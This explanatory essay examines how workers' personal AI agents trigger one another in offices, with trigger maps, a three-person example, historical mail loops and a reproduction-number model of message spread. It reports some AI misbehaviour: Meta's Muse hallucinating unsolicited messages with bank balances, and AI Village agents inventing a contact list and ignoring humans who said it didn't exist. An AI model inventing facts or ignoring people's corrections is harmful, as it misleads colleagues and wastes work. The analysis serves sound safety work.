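# When many workers' AI agents act on each other in one workplace

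## Personal agents at work and how one sets off another

A personal agent is software that uses a language model to act for one person, its owner, with access to the owner's messages, files and calendar. Research papers often call the owner the "principal". The agent can answer an email, move a meeting, update a ticket (an entry in a shared list of jobs) or remind a colleague that something is late. In a growing number of offices, several workers each have their own agent.

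When two colleagues have agents, a message from one agent can make the other run, and the second agent's answer can make the first run again. This can happen without either owner planning it or even being at a desk. A nudge is a message or change by one agent that prompts another owner's agent to act. Mail autoresponders, Wikipedia's editing bots and online shops' pricing programs set one another off long before language models, but each did only one narrow thing. A personal agent can do most of what its owner does at a keyboard, so it can set off another agent in many more ways.

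### What makes an agent run

A language model by itself turns text into more text and does nothing between requests. The program around it, called the harness, gives it tools (such as functions that send an email or edit a calendar), a memory, and rules for when to run. A run goes roughly as follows. When something happens, the harness gathers the relevant text, such as a new message, the earlier conversation and the owner's standing instructions, and passes it to the model. The model outputs either text for somebody to read or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, feeds the result back and lets the model continue. The run ends when the model requests no more tools, and the agent is then idle.

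A trigger is an event that starts a run, such as a new message, a changed file or a timer, and it need not come from the owner. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's description of its own staff using dots, the company's personal agents: "A bug appears in Slack, and dots immediately start investigating." (Slack is a workplace chat service.) When the owner is busy elsewhere, a dot also looks through the connected apps for something useful to do, using tools that can read but not write. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

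A heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent at regular intervals, even when nobody has asked for anything. Each time, the model is shown the owner's open business and asked whether any of it needs attention. A heartbeat can therefore start an exchange unprompted or restart one that had died down.

It can also produce messages that have no basis in fact. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, relays a Reuters investigation of Muse, Meta's personal agent, which had been sending Meta's staff unsolicited messages. One employee was chatting about tides and fishing weather when Muse added the balances of two bank accounts. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team attributed such messages to hallucination, meaning that the model invented things, and traced them to built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. An owner may dismiss an invented reminder, but a colleague's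 agent that receives one has little to tell it apart from a real one.

Vendors have limited what these agents can do without approval. With Muse, a separate system named Sentinel checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the owner, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Meta's executives also worried that people who must approve every small thing will approve by reflex, so Muse does lower-risk tasks that the owner has already authorized without asking again. Dots ask before sensitive actions, and *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) gives the examples of changing a password, permanently deleting data and installing software. These limits are sensible for protecting an owner from the effects of a single action. A polite reminder to a colleague looks harmless by that standard, but it is the kind of action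 that sets off another person's agent.

### How far they have come into offices

The best public account of agents interacting inside one company concerns Meta. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO*, that employees had started using personal agent tools such as My Claw. My Claw had access to an employee's chat logs and work files, and could contact colleagues or their agents on the employee's behalf. The internal message board had a group where employees' agents talked to each other. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and only some of them described the group, so the report is decent evidence that the group existed but almost no evidence of how much the agents used it.

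Meta is not a typical office. At the time, it counted the use of AI tools in performance reviews. It later dropped that criterion, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, which cites reporting by Wired, but kept encouraging staff to try Hatch, an agent platform it had not yet released. It also moved its internal chat from Google Chat to Slack. In a memo, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, explained the move by calling Slack "the strongest platform available today for agents".

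Personal agents reached ordinary offices in autumn 2026. Meta launched Muse as a consumer product in September, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by late November, according to Ma. On 29 September, Meta connected it to a range of tools that small businesses use. Fried (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that OpenAI launched dots the same day, with one dot per user to start and a cloud computer for each. From 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, every member of an eligible Enterprise workspace could create a dot unless an administrator opted out. Workplaces whose administrators took no action may therefore already have many personal agents.

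Workers also bring their own agents. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) cites workplace telemetry showing that Muse touched corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks. These are shares of companies, so a firm where one person connected one work account could presumably count the same as a firm where everybody did. Still, the figures suggest that a list of the agents a company has bought will omit some of the agents in use there.

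None of these numbers counts messages between agents. My Claw agents reportedly contacted each other at work. The public evidence on Muse and dots is mostly about what the products can do.

### Four routes from one agent to another

The simplest way for one agent to set off another is a direct message, sent by email, chat or a protocol made for agents. My Claw used this route. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses so that people can copy a dot into a conversation, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). If an agent reads its owner's inbox, any email to the owner can trigger it, even if the agent has no address of its own. The sender may not know that an agent reads the inbox.

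In a group channel, one post reaches every member and so can trigger every member's agent at once. Some newer chat services make this more likely. *Cette messagerie veut faire des agents IA de vrais collègues de travail* (Legouge, 2026) describes Ando, a service where agents join the same channels as the staff, follow the discussion, message each other and step in without anyone calling on them.

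Two agents can also affect each other through a shared object, without exchanging messages. One agent changes a calendar entry, ticket or document, and that change triggers the other to run. Forlini reports that in ChatGPT Space, OpenAI's shared work area, several people and several agents can edit one slide deck at the same time. These interactions are easy to overlook because the evidence is in the edit history rather than the chat logs.

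In the last route, people carry one AI system's output to another. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own university in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*. A professor's agent sends him daily research updates. He picks out what might matter to a student's project and sends the student a question. The student gives the question to an AI project that holds his literature review, edits the answer a bit and sends it back. People slow the exchange, and someone who reads carefully can end it, but someone who pastes without reading only delays it. No permission setting closes this route either.

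### Why an office is not a team of agents

Programmers already run teams of agents with systems such as Claude Teams, CrewAI and AutoGen. The lessons from those teams apply only in part to workers' personal agents because, as Chugh and colleagues point out, each team has a single principal. One person writes all the instructions, can read all the logs and can switch the whole team off.

Each owner instructs their own agent, usually without telling anyone else what the instructions are. Each agent works from private context, such as its owner's mail, files and calendar, much of which it should not share. A common notebook that all the agents read and update would simplify coordination, but Chugh and colleagues judge it infeasible where agents must manage their own private context. The owners' aims only partly overlap. Everyone may want the report finished but disagree about who stays late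 to finish it, so an agreement between agents can be a bad result for one of the owners. Each owner sees only their own agent's conversations, so nobody may notice a pattern that spans several agents' conversations.

The harness does not make up for this. Chugh and colleagues call today's harness *personal* because it manages an agent's private context and its dealings with its owner, but leaves dealings with other people's agents largely to the model. Developers usually train models to be helpful and to go along with requests. In the paper's trials, agents also tried by default to answer every message they received.

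Agents in one workplace have an advantage over agents meeting on the open internet because their users share an employer, which can write rules for everyone and in principle collect all the logs. That advantage shrinks quickly if some agents run in Meta's cloud, others in OpenAI's, and a few on private accounts the employer doesn't know about.

### An office of three

In an invented office, Ana has promised a quarterly report to a client she looks after. Ben writes the report, and Chloe supplies its sales figures. They share a chat channel, a calendar and a ticket for the report, which was due on Monday. Each has a personal agent, set up as follows.

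| Owner | What triggers the agent | What the owner told it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A heartbeat every 30 minutes; messages to Ana or in the channel; changes to the ticket | Chase anything overdue. The client must have the report by Wednesday. |
| Ben | Messages to Ben or in the channel; changes to the ticket | Answer questions about the report. Ask colleagues for whatever is missing. |
| Chloe | Messages to Chloe or in the channel; changes to the ticket or the calendar | Protect the time for the audit. Keep due dates realistic. |

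At nine on Tuesday, the heartbeat wakes Ana's agent, which finds that the ticket is a day overdue. Ana is in a meeting and hasn't asked her agent to do anything. The agent sends Ben's agent the nudge, a direct message asking when the report will be ready.

The message triggers Ben's agent. Ben's draft is missing Chloe's figures, so his agent tells Ana's agent that the report is waiting on them and posts in the channel to ask Chloe for them. That post triggers Chloe's and Ana's agents. Chloe's agent sees that the audit fills her calendar until Thursday, so it moves the ticket's due date to Thursday. Ana's agent replies in the channel that the client expects the report on Wednesday.

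The change to the ticket triggers Ana's and Ben's agents. Ana's agent sets the date back to Wednesday, and this time Chloe's agent doesn't change it. Ben's agent writes him a summary of the morning. He reads it over lunch and copies two sentences into an email to Chloe. Her agent replies that the figures will come on Thursday.

One nudge has led to eight more messages and changes, through all four routes. It also set off several runs that ended without sending anything. Every agent followed its owner's instructions, but the figures that were missing at nine are still missing.

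### Names for what can go wrong

The chain of agent actions that Tuesday stopped on its own. With slightly different instructions, it might have continued in one of several ways, which need separate names because they need different remedies.

- A *reply loop* is an exchange in which each automatic message causes the next, with no condition that ends it. Ben's agent thanks Ana's agent for its patience, Ana's agent acknowledges the thanks, and Ben's agent acknowledges that.
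- A *livelock* is a state in which agents keep acting and answering but never reach the result they are working towards. All three agents propose times for Chloe to hand over the figures, and each new proposal clashes with somebody's calendar.
- A *revert war* is two or more agents repeatedly undoing each other's changes to the same object. Chloe's agent moves the due date to Thursday, Ana's agent moves it back to Wednesday, and Chloe's agent moves it to Thursday again.
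- A *cascade* is a spread in which one action sets off several others, each of which may set off more. Ben's agent posts one question in the channel, two agents respond, and each response triggers the rest of the office.

Reply loops, livelocks, revert wars and cascades can occur together, and message traffic alone may not be enough to distinguish them. A reply loop can begin after the work is done. In a meeting-scheduling experiment by Chugh and colleagues, agents kept exchanging pleasantries after they had booked the meeting. In a livelock, the agents never finish the work, so cutting off their messages doesn't solve the original problem. A revert war may involve no messages. A cascade can be harmless if most of the actions it triggers don't trigger others.

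## Mapping which agents can set off which

A reply loop or a revert war keeps going only if an agent's actions end up triggering that same agent again, usually through another worker's agent. Anyone who knows what triggers each agent and what each one can write to can look for such cycles on paper before any of the agents run.

### Drawing the map

1. List every agent in the office. Include the ones that staff brought themselves, and older automatic programs such as out-of-office replies and ticket reminders.
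2. Write down what triggers each one. If an agent has a heartbeat, add whatever it reads when it wakes, because a change to any of those things can set it off too, only later.
3. Write down everything each one can write to, such as inboxes, channels, calendars, tickets and documents. Go by its permissions and ignore its instructions. An agent whose owner told it only to answer questions may still have a tool for moving meetings, and the model may use it.
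4. Draw an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can write to something that triggers the second. Label the arrow with the place it runs through.
5. Look for closed paths, meaning routes along the arrows that return to where they started. Each is a possible loop. An arrow from an agent to itself counts.

Large channels make this drawing unreadable. If all 50 agents in a channel can trigger each other, the map needs 50 × 49, or 2,450, arrows. It is easier to draw the channel as its own point, with one arrow in from each agent that can post and one arrow out to each agent that a post triggers, which takes at most 100 arrows.

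You can also check a big map by hand for closed paths. You cross out every point that has no arrow coming in or no arrow going out, along with its remaining arrows, and repeat until there is nothing more to cross out. If any points are left, they contain a closed path.

A closed path means only that a loop could happen. Whether it does depends on what the agents write, and most exchanges between two agents that can message each other will end normally. Finding no closed path is stronger evidence, because it rules out a loop by any route on the map. Few offices will get that result, since two agents that can trigger each other already form a closed path. It is therefore more useful to ask what would stop each loop if it started.

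### The office of three on paper

On the Tuesday of the late report, Ben's agent only sent messages. Suppose Ben now also lets it book time in the shared calendar, so it can arrange for Chloe to hand over her figures. The map then has 17 arrows.

| Place | Whose agents can write to it | Whose agents it triggers | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | Ana's, Ben's, Chloe's | The recipient's | 6 |
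| Channel | Ana's, Ben's, Chloe's | Ana's, Ben's, Chloe's | 6 |
| Ticket | Ana's, Chloe's | Ana's, Ben's, Chloe's | 4 |
| Calendar | Ben's, Chloe's | Chloe's | 1 |

The count leaves out arrows from an agent to itself because the harnesses in this office, unlike some others, ignore an agent's own posts and changes.

The twelve message arrows connect everybody to everybody, so a map of messages alone would already show plenty of closed paths. Somebody who saw only those might limit how often the agents write to each other and consider the job done. But the other five arrows form closed paths of their own. One of them runs through all three agents:

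- Ben's agent books Chloe for half an hour on Wednesday morning.
- The booking triggers Chloe's agent. The slot clashes with the audit, so her agent deletes the booking and moves the report's due date to Thursday.
- The new date triggers Ana's agent, which changes it back to Wednesday because of the client.
- That change triggers Ben's agent. It finds a report due on Wednesday, no figures and no booking, so it books Chloe again.

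Nobody has sent a message, so a limit on messages would do nothing. On the earlier Tuesday, Chloe's agent left the date alone after Ana's agent had restored it, so a trial of those two agents together might well have passed. Ben then completed the path by changing a permission in his own settings, which Ana and Chloe had no reason to hear about. The office therefore has to update the map when permissions change as well as when a new agent arrives.

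Agents can affect each other through shared files in the same way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and, in the chat, asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Mainly because of the file, four agents spent four days searching for the list, ignoring people who told them it didn't exist, until a human stepped in.

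The map should also have a dashed arrow wherever people regularly paste one agent's output into another's input. These connections are slower and less certain than the others, but they can complete a closed path.

### Vacation programs that answered each other

Email users ran into unmapped cycles decades ago, with programs that only replied that their owner was away. dm (1985), in *Problems with automatic ("answering machine") mail responders*, tells of a user of the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, who built such a feature, told friends about it and left on vacation. One friend copied the feature, wrote back "Great idea!  I did it, too!" and also left. The first user's program answered the note, and the friend's program answered that reply. The story was already old when dm told it, so the details may have been embellished, but the mechanism can be mapped as two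 agents, each with an arrow to the other.

A single program that answers mail automatically can form a loop with a mailing list, because the list sends a copy of each message it receives to every member. In 1989, a subscriber to SunSpots, a list about Sun computers, described in *Having fun in KY, wish you were here* what happened when his vacation program answered a message from the list. The list sent the answer to everybody, including him, and his program answered that too. The loop ended when he killed the program. He also asked to come off the list, but the moderator, Bill LeFebvre, could not find him on it. LeFebvre suspected that the man was getting his copies through a relay that served another network. If so, LeFebvre had no record of one of the connections that made the loop possible.

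The number of messages such a loop produced depended largely on how soon somebody looked. Lawrence's *Out-of-office replies* (2001) quotes a list owner who caught his loop in under two hours, after 114 messages. Williams's *loops with "out of office/vacation" autoresponders* (2001) reports a loop that sent 5,000 messages to a new list's members before anyone caught it. The longest-running case is in Von Rospach's *mail loops* (2001). A former employee's mail account answered everything with "I don't work here any more!", and the list software replied that it did not recognize the command. The exchange went on for over three months, with each reply appending the entire previous message, before Von Rospach found it by accident.

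When Williams removed the subscriber from the list, the flood to members stopped, but the subscriber's mail server then appeared to start a new loop with the list's administrative address, which handles requests to join or leave. Williams had cut only one of two closed paths. A map would have shown both if whoever drew it had counted the administrative address as a sender, but people tend to forget such addresses.

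People who map these triggers also forget notices. Launchpad's bug report *Infinite loops with Auto-Reply* describes a woman who came back from vacation to 3,500 messages saying that her message was waiting for a moderator's approval. Her out-of-office reply had gone to a moderated list, which correctly held it back and sent her a notice, and her program answered the notice. The report also blames a faulty mail setup on her side. Moderation protected the other members from the loop, but its notices kept the loop going. Offices that make agents wait for approval should check whether the "waiting for approval" notice can itself trigger an agent.

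Most of these loops sent one message for each message received, so they ran at a steady pace. Another contributor to the *mail loops* discussion described one that grew. Microsoft's Outlook sent two vacation replies to each message from Mailman, a list program, and Mailman answered each reply with an error. Two replies became four, then eight, and at that rate the tenth round alone has 1,024. On a map of who can trigger whom, this case looks identical to Von Rospach's three-month trickle, because the map shows the routes but not how many messages travel along them.

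Mail programs later gained marks that tell other programs not to reply.

### ARMM, which set itself off

The smallest closed path is a single arrow from an agent to itself. Richard Depew accidentally built one in March 1993 on Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups. Certain sites let people post anonymously, and Depew wanted moderators to be able to remove posts after they appeared. His program, ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation), was supposed to recognize posts from the anonymous sites and cancel them. A program cancels a Usenet post by sending another message, called a control message.

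The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, describes in its entry *ARMM* how a program set itself off. ARMM's test for anonymous Usenet posts also matched its own control messages, so it responded to each one with another. Over 200 of them landed in news.admin.policy, the group where people discussed how to run Usenet. Each message added text to the subject, identifier and other header lines of the previous one, until a single header filled several screens. The messages crashed at least one mail system and annoyed people who paid for their connection by use.

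The Jargon File dates the incident to the night of 30 March. Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* dates it to 31 March. Templeton found that it was the first Usenet posting anyone called spam. Depew apologized soon after the incident. Neither account explains what stopped the program.

A loop costs more than its message count suggests when the messages keep growing. If every message repeats the last one and adds a line, 200 messages contain 20,100 lines in total. A mail server in 1993 had to store all those lines. The total grows the same way when a personal agent quotes the whole conversation in each reply, and somebody pays for a model to read it.

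ARMM was a bad program, but the idea behind it was not obviously bad. According to Templeton, people later brought newsgroup spam under control by applying the same principle with better engineering. Depew missed a small precaution, which was to check whether his program's output could match its own trigger. This is the first thing to check for any agent that both reads and posts in one channel.

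### Storms made by people

Some of the best-known floods of office email came mostly from people replying, rather than from programs answering programs. In 1997, an unwanted thread among 25,000 people on a Microsoft mailing list named Bedlam DL3 brought down the company's email server for two days, according to CBS News' *More than 11,000 at Microsoft said to be ensnared*. Employees again wrote the replies in the 2019 incident that the headline describes.

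Microsoft's *The cries of "Oh no!" emerge from each office as the realization slowly dawns* (2012) describes how another storm began. Somebody in the IT department emailed a large list, asking people to check whether their server had moved to a new data center and to "Reply to All" if it had not. Experienced employees realized that this request would set off a storm.

Mailing lists amplify both email storms and autoresponder loops by turning one message into thousands. The two differ in who decides to reply. People in a storm may reply to complain or to ask to leave the list, but they get bored, go home and can understand a request to stop. Von Rospach's two programs ran for three months because programs don't get bored. So the size of the Bedlam storm is poor evidence of how large a loop between agents would become, and training staff not to press "reply all" would not stop one.

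Personal agents could blur this distinction. If many people on a list have agents that read their inboxes and are allowed to answer for them, a message like the one about servers could draw thousands of prompt, helpful replies from agents while their owners are asleep. An office should therefore include its large lists in the map, even if no agent has ever posted to them.

### An old name for the problem

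Telephone engineers called this kind of trouble *feature interaction*, where functions that each work properly alone conflict when people combine them. For example, if Ana forwards her calls to Ben and Ben forwards his to Ana, a call to either one loops between them unless the exchange has a limit, even though each phone is working as its owner set it. Forwarding can also defeat other features, such as call blocking. If Ana blocks a caller who then rings Ben, and Ben's phone forwards to hers, the caller may get through.

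Testing each function separately cannot catch this, because each one works correctly on its own. Robert Hall studied the same problem in email, where different people had written the filters, autoresponders and security features at different times. He combined ten common features and found 27 interactions. Resolving them required changes to nine of the ten features, and the designers could know what to change only after combining them. This is a problem for the usual way of building software, in which each team perfects its own part and expects the parts to fit.

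In *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*, Calder and Miller (2003) built on Hall's model and automated the search for interactions. They state a property that a feature should guarantee, then check whether it still holds when another feature is switched on. They also extended the analysis to any number of email clients, which matters because a result for two or three clients does not by itself show what happens with 300.

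In an office with personal agents, each owner's instructions work like a set of features. "Protect the time for the audit" and "The client must have the report by Wednesday" are both reasonable, but they conflict. Hall could write down what each of his ten features did, but an owner can give an agent a new instruction in plain language at any time, and the model may have to interpret it in a case nobody foresaw. Checking every combination therefore seems out of reach. The trigger map is a cruder tool that records only where an agent can write, not what it will write, so most new instructions leave it unchanged.

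### Searching agent code for endless loops

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that automates part of this search for individual agent projects. It checks a project's code for "infinite agentic loops" without running the code.

IAL-Scan first turns the code into a list of facts: where the program repeats something, where it calls a model or a tool, where it adds to a stored conversation, and which limits it sets. Some connections between these are hard to see in the code. For example, a programmer may register a tool in one file, and the framework (a ready-made library for building agents) calls it later when the model's output calls for it. IAL-Scan therefore includes descriptions of how eight common frameworks behave and uses them to fill in those connections.

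The tool then builds a graph like the office map, except that most of the points are steps in a program. It finds groups of points in which every point can reach every other. Any closed path lies inside such a group. The tool keeps the groups that the program can enter and that lead to something costly, such as a model call, or to a conversation that keeps growing.

Agents work by looping, so most closed paths are harmless. The tool has to check whether a firm limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's answer does not count as a firm limit, because the model may never produce that answer. A limit that covers only part of the path is not enough either. For example, a cap on an inner agent's turns does not stop an outer loop from repeatedly starting that agent afresh.

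One of the failures was in an NVIDIA project for building a virtual assistant. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and asked again, with no limit on attempts. If the model kept returning nothing, the program would keep asking, sending a longer conversation each time.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects. The graph search produced 340 candidates, and a language model cut these to 74 by discarding the ones that looked harmless. Two of the researchers then inspected all 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision (the share of reports that were right) of 91.9%. All 68 lacked a firm limit on the repeated path. Fourteen were conversations between several agents with no cap on turns, the type closest to a reply loop in an office.

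Forty-seven projects out of 6,549 is less than 1%, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers checked the extra warnings from two other methods and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, and nobody has read all 6,549 projects to count the rest. The filtering also varies between runs, keeping 64 and 60 of the 68 on two repeats. However, a "confirmed" failure is a path in the code that has no firm limit, and it may never have run out of control in use.

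The researchers also gave the search to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which found 50 of the 68 failures and reported many more that were not on the list. The comparison somewhat favors IAL-Scan, because the 68 are all failures that IAL-Scan had found, and Codex hit a time limit or an error in 75 of the 264 projects. Still, it suggests that asking a general-purpose agent to "check for loops" is a weak substitute for building the graph.

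### Cycles that no single program contains

IAL-Scan could correctly find nothing wrong with the program behind Ben's agent. A change to the ticket starts a run, the agent books a slot, and the run ends. In the code, the booking is a request to an outside calendar service, and nothing in Ben's program leads from the calendar back to the ticket. The rest of the closed path runs through Chloe's agent and Ana's. IAL-Scan examines one project at a time, so it can't detect the whole path.

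The limits inside each program do not help either. Suppose Ben's agent may take at most 20 turns in a run. Each booking takes perhaps three turns, and the count resets with the next trigger, so the loop can continue without reaching the limit. Hou and colleagues warn about this kind of misplaced cap, but here the outer loop runs through three people's agents and no programmer wrote it.

Scanning all three programs would not reveal the whole path, because much of it is not in the code. Ana, Ben and Chloe might all use the same product, with identical code. The path depends on Ben granting calendar access, Chloe's agent watching the calendar, and the instructions the three owners wrote. Hou and colleagues also exclude cases where agents make no progress but the code doesn't show it, which probably covers many livelocks. A code scan is still useful for agents a company builds itself, but the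 company may not be able to see the code of agents it buys.

Whoever maps the office therefore needs every owner's settings, and usually only the employer can ask for them. Traffic records can fill some gaps. Reid and colleagues recommend a "network interaction graph", which shows overseers how information flows between agents. A graph drawn from traffic will reveal routes that owners forgot to list, such as LeFebvre's relay. It cannot show a route that no agent has used yet, so it does not replace the map drawn from permissions.

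Neither drawing shows anything outside the employer's own systems. Ana's client, for example, may have an agent that reads the client's mail. Reid and colleagues warn that agents in different organizations can produce failures beyond the reach of any single organization's controls. A cautious drawing would show each outside address as a point with arrows in both directions, because anything sent there may trigger an automatic reply.

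## Estimating whether a message dies out or multiplies

Whether a loop trickles along, like Von Rospach's, or doubles every round, like the one between Outlook and Mailman, depends on how many further messages each message causes. The average of that count is the reproduction number, R. The term comes from the study of epidemics, where it means the number of people one sick person infects. For agents,

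R = (number of agents a message wakes) × (average number of messages each of them then sends)

"Messages" here includes both replies and nudges to third parties. An agent that wakes, reads and sends nothing adds zero to R, though somebody still pays for the reading.

### From R to a total

Suppose one message starts an exchange. On average it causes R more. Each of those also causes R more, so the next round has R² messages and the one after that has R³. Counting the first message, the expected total T is

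T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Everything after the 1 is R times the whole sum, so T = 1 + R × T, which rearranges to T = 1/(1 − R).

This works only if R is below 1, because otherwise the rounds don't shrink fast enough for the sum to settle. If R is above 1, each round is on average bigger than the last, and the sum grows without limit. Real exchanges do have limits. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), which models the spread of activity among agents in the same way, lists several: the number of agents, the amount of text they can take in, and the capacity of their channels. In an office, the first limit people notice may be the cost of running the agents.

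Take a channel of ten agents, where a post by one wakes the other nine and each sends at most one reply.

| Chance that an agent replies | R | Expected messages in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 0.08 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.11 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 1.08 | No limit |

An owner would probably not notice whether an agent answers 8 posts in 100 or 12, but at the higher rate messages can multiply instead of dying out. Adding agents can have the same effect, even if nobody changes any instructions. If the reply chance stays at 0.08, a thirteenth agent raises R to 0.96 and the expected total to 25, and a fourteenth raises R to 1.04.

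Even when R is above 1, an exchange can die out by chance. With a reply chance of 0.12, the first post gets no answer about a third of the time, and other exchanges end after a few replies. If the agents decide independently, about 84% of exchanges die out and 16% keep growing. *Epidemic Risk from Cholera Introductions into Mexico* describes the same effect in disease, where some first cases fail to start a major outbreak by chance even when R is above 1. Somebody who tried five posts in this channel would see all five die out about 41% of the time, and might conclude that the channel was safe.

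### Two agents

With only two agents, a message wakes one recipient. If each agent sends at most one reply to a message, R equals the chance of a reply, q, and the expected length of the exchange is 1/(1 − q) messages. A reply chance of 0.9 gives 10 messages, 0.98 gives 50 and 0.99 gives 100. If q is 1, both agents answer every message, and the exchange is a reply loop.

Some exchanges will be much longer than average. At 0.98, about 13% of them go past 100 messages. But the exchange cannot multiply, because there is never more than one message waiting for an answer. It costs money at a steady rate, or at a rising rate if each message quotes all the earlier ones.

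The two agents can have different chances of replying. Suppose Ana's agent writes first, Ben's agent always replies, and Ana's agent answers half of those replies. The chance of completing a full round is 1 × 0.5, and the expected total is four messages. A two-agent exchange will therefore end if one agent leaves some messages unanswered, even if the other answers everything.

### Working out R from past messages

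An office with message logs can estimate R by rearranging the formula to R = 1 − 1/T. If 200 opening messages led to 500 messages in total, T is 2.5 and R is 0.6. The office has to tell opening messages from replies, but it doesn't have to work out which message caused which.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, used this method on monkeypox cases recorded in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the 1980s. They estimated R at 0.30 from the sizes of the infection chains and got the same value from detailed records of who infected whom.

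Gaps in the records can bias the estimate in either direction. If cases go missing at random, the chains look shorter than they were and the estimate is too low. If investigators find nearly every case in the chains they notice but miss many small chains entirely, the estimate is too high. An office that studies only the exchanges people complained about would overestimate for this reason. Treating two separate chains as one also raises the estimate. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found the method fairly robust when at least 80% of cases were on record. The method assumes that every chain has ended, so it cannot produce an estimate for an exchange that is still running.

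Two offices with the same R can also differ greatly in the size of their largest message chains. Some monkeypox patients infected far more people than others did. When the researchers accounted for this, they calculated a 95% chance that the largest of 100 chains would have fewer than 17 cases. When they assumed that infection was spread more evenly, the figure fell from 17 to 10. A single agent that answers everybody, among colleagues' agents that rarely answer, would presumably also make the largest chains larger.

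*Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) measured how many replies messages drew in the first week of Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. Posts that drew any comments got an average of 5.57 direct replies each. Comments on those posts averaged 0.153 replies, and replies to those comments averaged 0.008.

Because the opening post drew many more replies than later messages did, Eziz used a version of the formula that treats it separately: expected comments = (replies to the post)/(1 − R for comments). With an R of 0.154, estimated from how quickly threads thinned out, this gives 6.6 comments per thread, close to the actual average of 6.43. The match is limited support for the formula, because 5.57 of the 6.6 comments are direct replies to the post, which were measured rather than predicted.

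Messages on Moltbook were far from multiplying. I don't expect an office to be as quiet, because Moltbook's agents had thousands of other posts to look at and no reports to finish, while Ben's agent has instructions to answer questions about the report. When Moltbook's agents replied, half of the first replies arrived within 4.55 seconds. At R = 1.08, the average size of a round doubles every nine rounds, which takes about 41 seconds if each round takes 4.55 seconds.

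### Where a single R misleads

The formula assumes that the chance of a reply stays the same from one message to the next. On Moltbook, it fell sharply one level down the thread and varied by subject. About 11% of comments in the social and casual forums got a reply, compared with 1.7% in the technical ones.

Whether an agent passes on a message can also depend on how many other agents have already done so. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. They tested each combination of numbers 200 times. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

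They then simulated networks of 1,000 such agents. The measured responses predicted how far a post would spread, but only if the measurements accounted for how many accounts each agent followed. This supports predicting a group's behavior from that of its members. It also suggests that the chance of a reply in a chat between two agents is a poor guide to the chance in a channel of fifty. The experiment used one small model with no memory, and each agent could share a post only once, so the percentages probably won't apply to an office.

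The estimate also assumes that agents decide independently, but agents that run on the same model with similar instructions may all react to the same kind of message. Suppose that 95% of posts in the ten-agent channel are routine, with a reply chance of 0.06, and 5% mention a missed deadline, with a reply chance of 0.46. The average reply chance is still 0.08, which gives an apparently safe R of 0.72. But R is 0.54 for routine posts and 4.14 for posts that mention a missed deadline, and replies to the latter will probably mention the deadline too. It is therefore worth estimating R separately for the messages most likely to provoke a response.

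R counts only messages that other messages cause, so it leaves out those triggered by heartbeats. If ten timers go off at nine o'clock, ten agents may find the same overdue ticket and post ten reminders before any of them has read the others. At R = 0.72, ten opening messages lead to about 36 in all. The result could be worse if agents respond to how many others have shared a message, as they did in Baumann and Starnini's simulations. In one type of network they simulated, a post reached half the agents only if enough of them had shared it at the start, with the threshold between 6% and 15% depending on the post.

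Agents on Moltbook reportedly checked in about every four hours, but Eziz found almost no sign that they did so at the same time. Office agents may be more synchronized if they share a vendor's default timer or a nine o'clock start.

### What happened as teams of coding agents grew

If each agent's chance of replying stayed fixed, R would rise with every agent added to a channel. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) counted messages in teams of coding agents of different sizes. In one set of runs, each agent held some or none of the specification for a small program, and the team had to piece together the full specification.

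| Agents | Messages per run | Sender–recipient pairs | Messages per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 56 | 1.3 |

The total number of messages grew almost twelvefold as the team grew from two agents to eight, but it would have reached about 171 if each pair had kept up the two-agent rate. Destefanis and Aste attribute much of the growth to a round of introductions early in the run, after which most pairs had little more to exchange.

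These counts do not measure R. The agents collected their messages when they chose to, all worked for one person, and had a task that ended. Agents that schedule a meeting for several owners come closer to office conditions. Still, the falling rate per pair is some evidence that a bigger group does not necessarily produce proportionally more replies.

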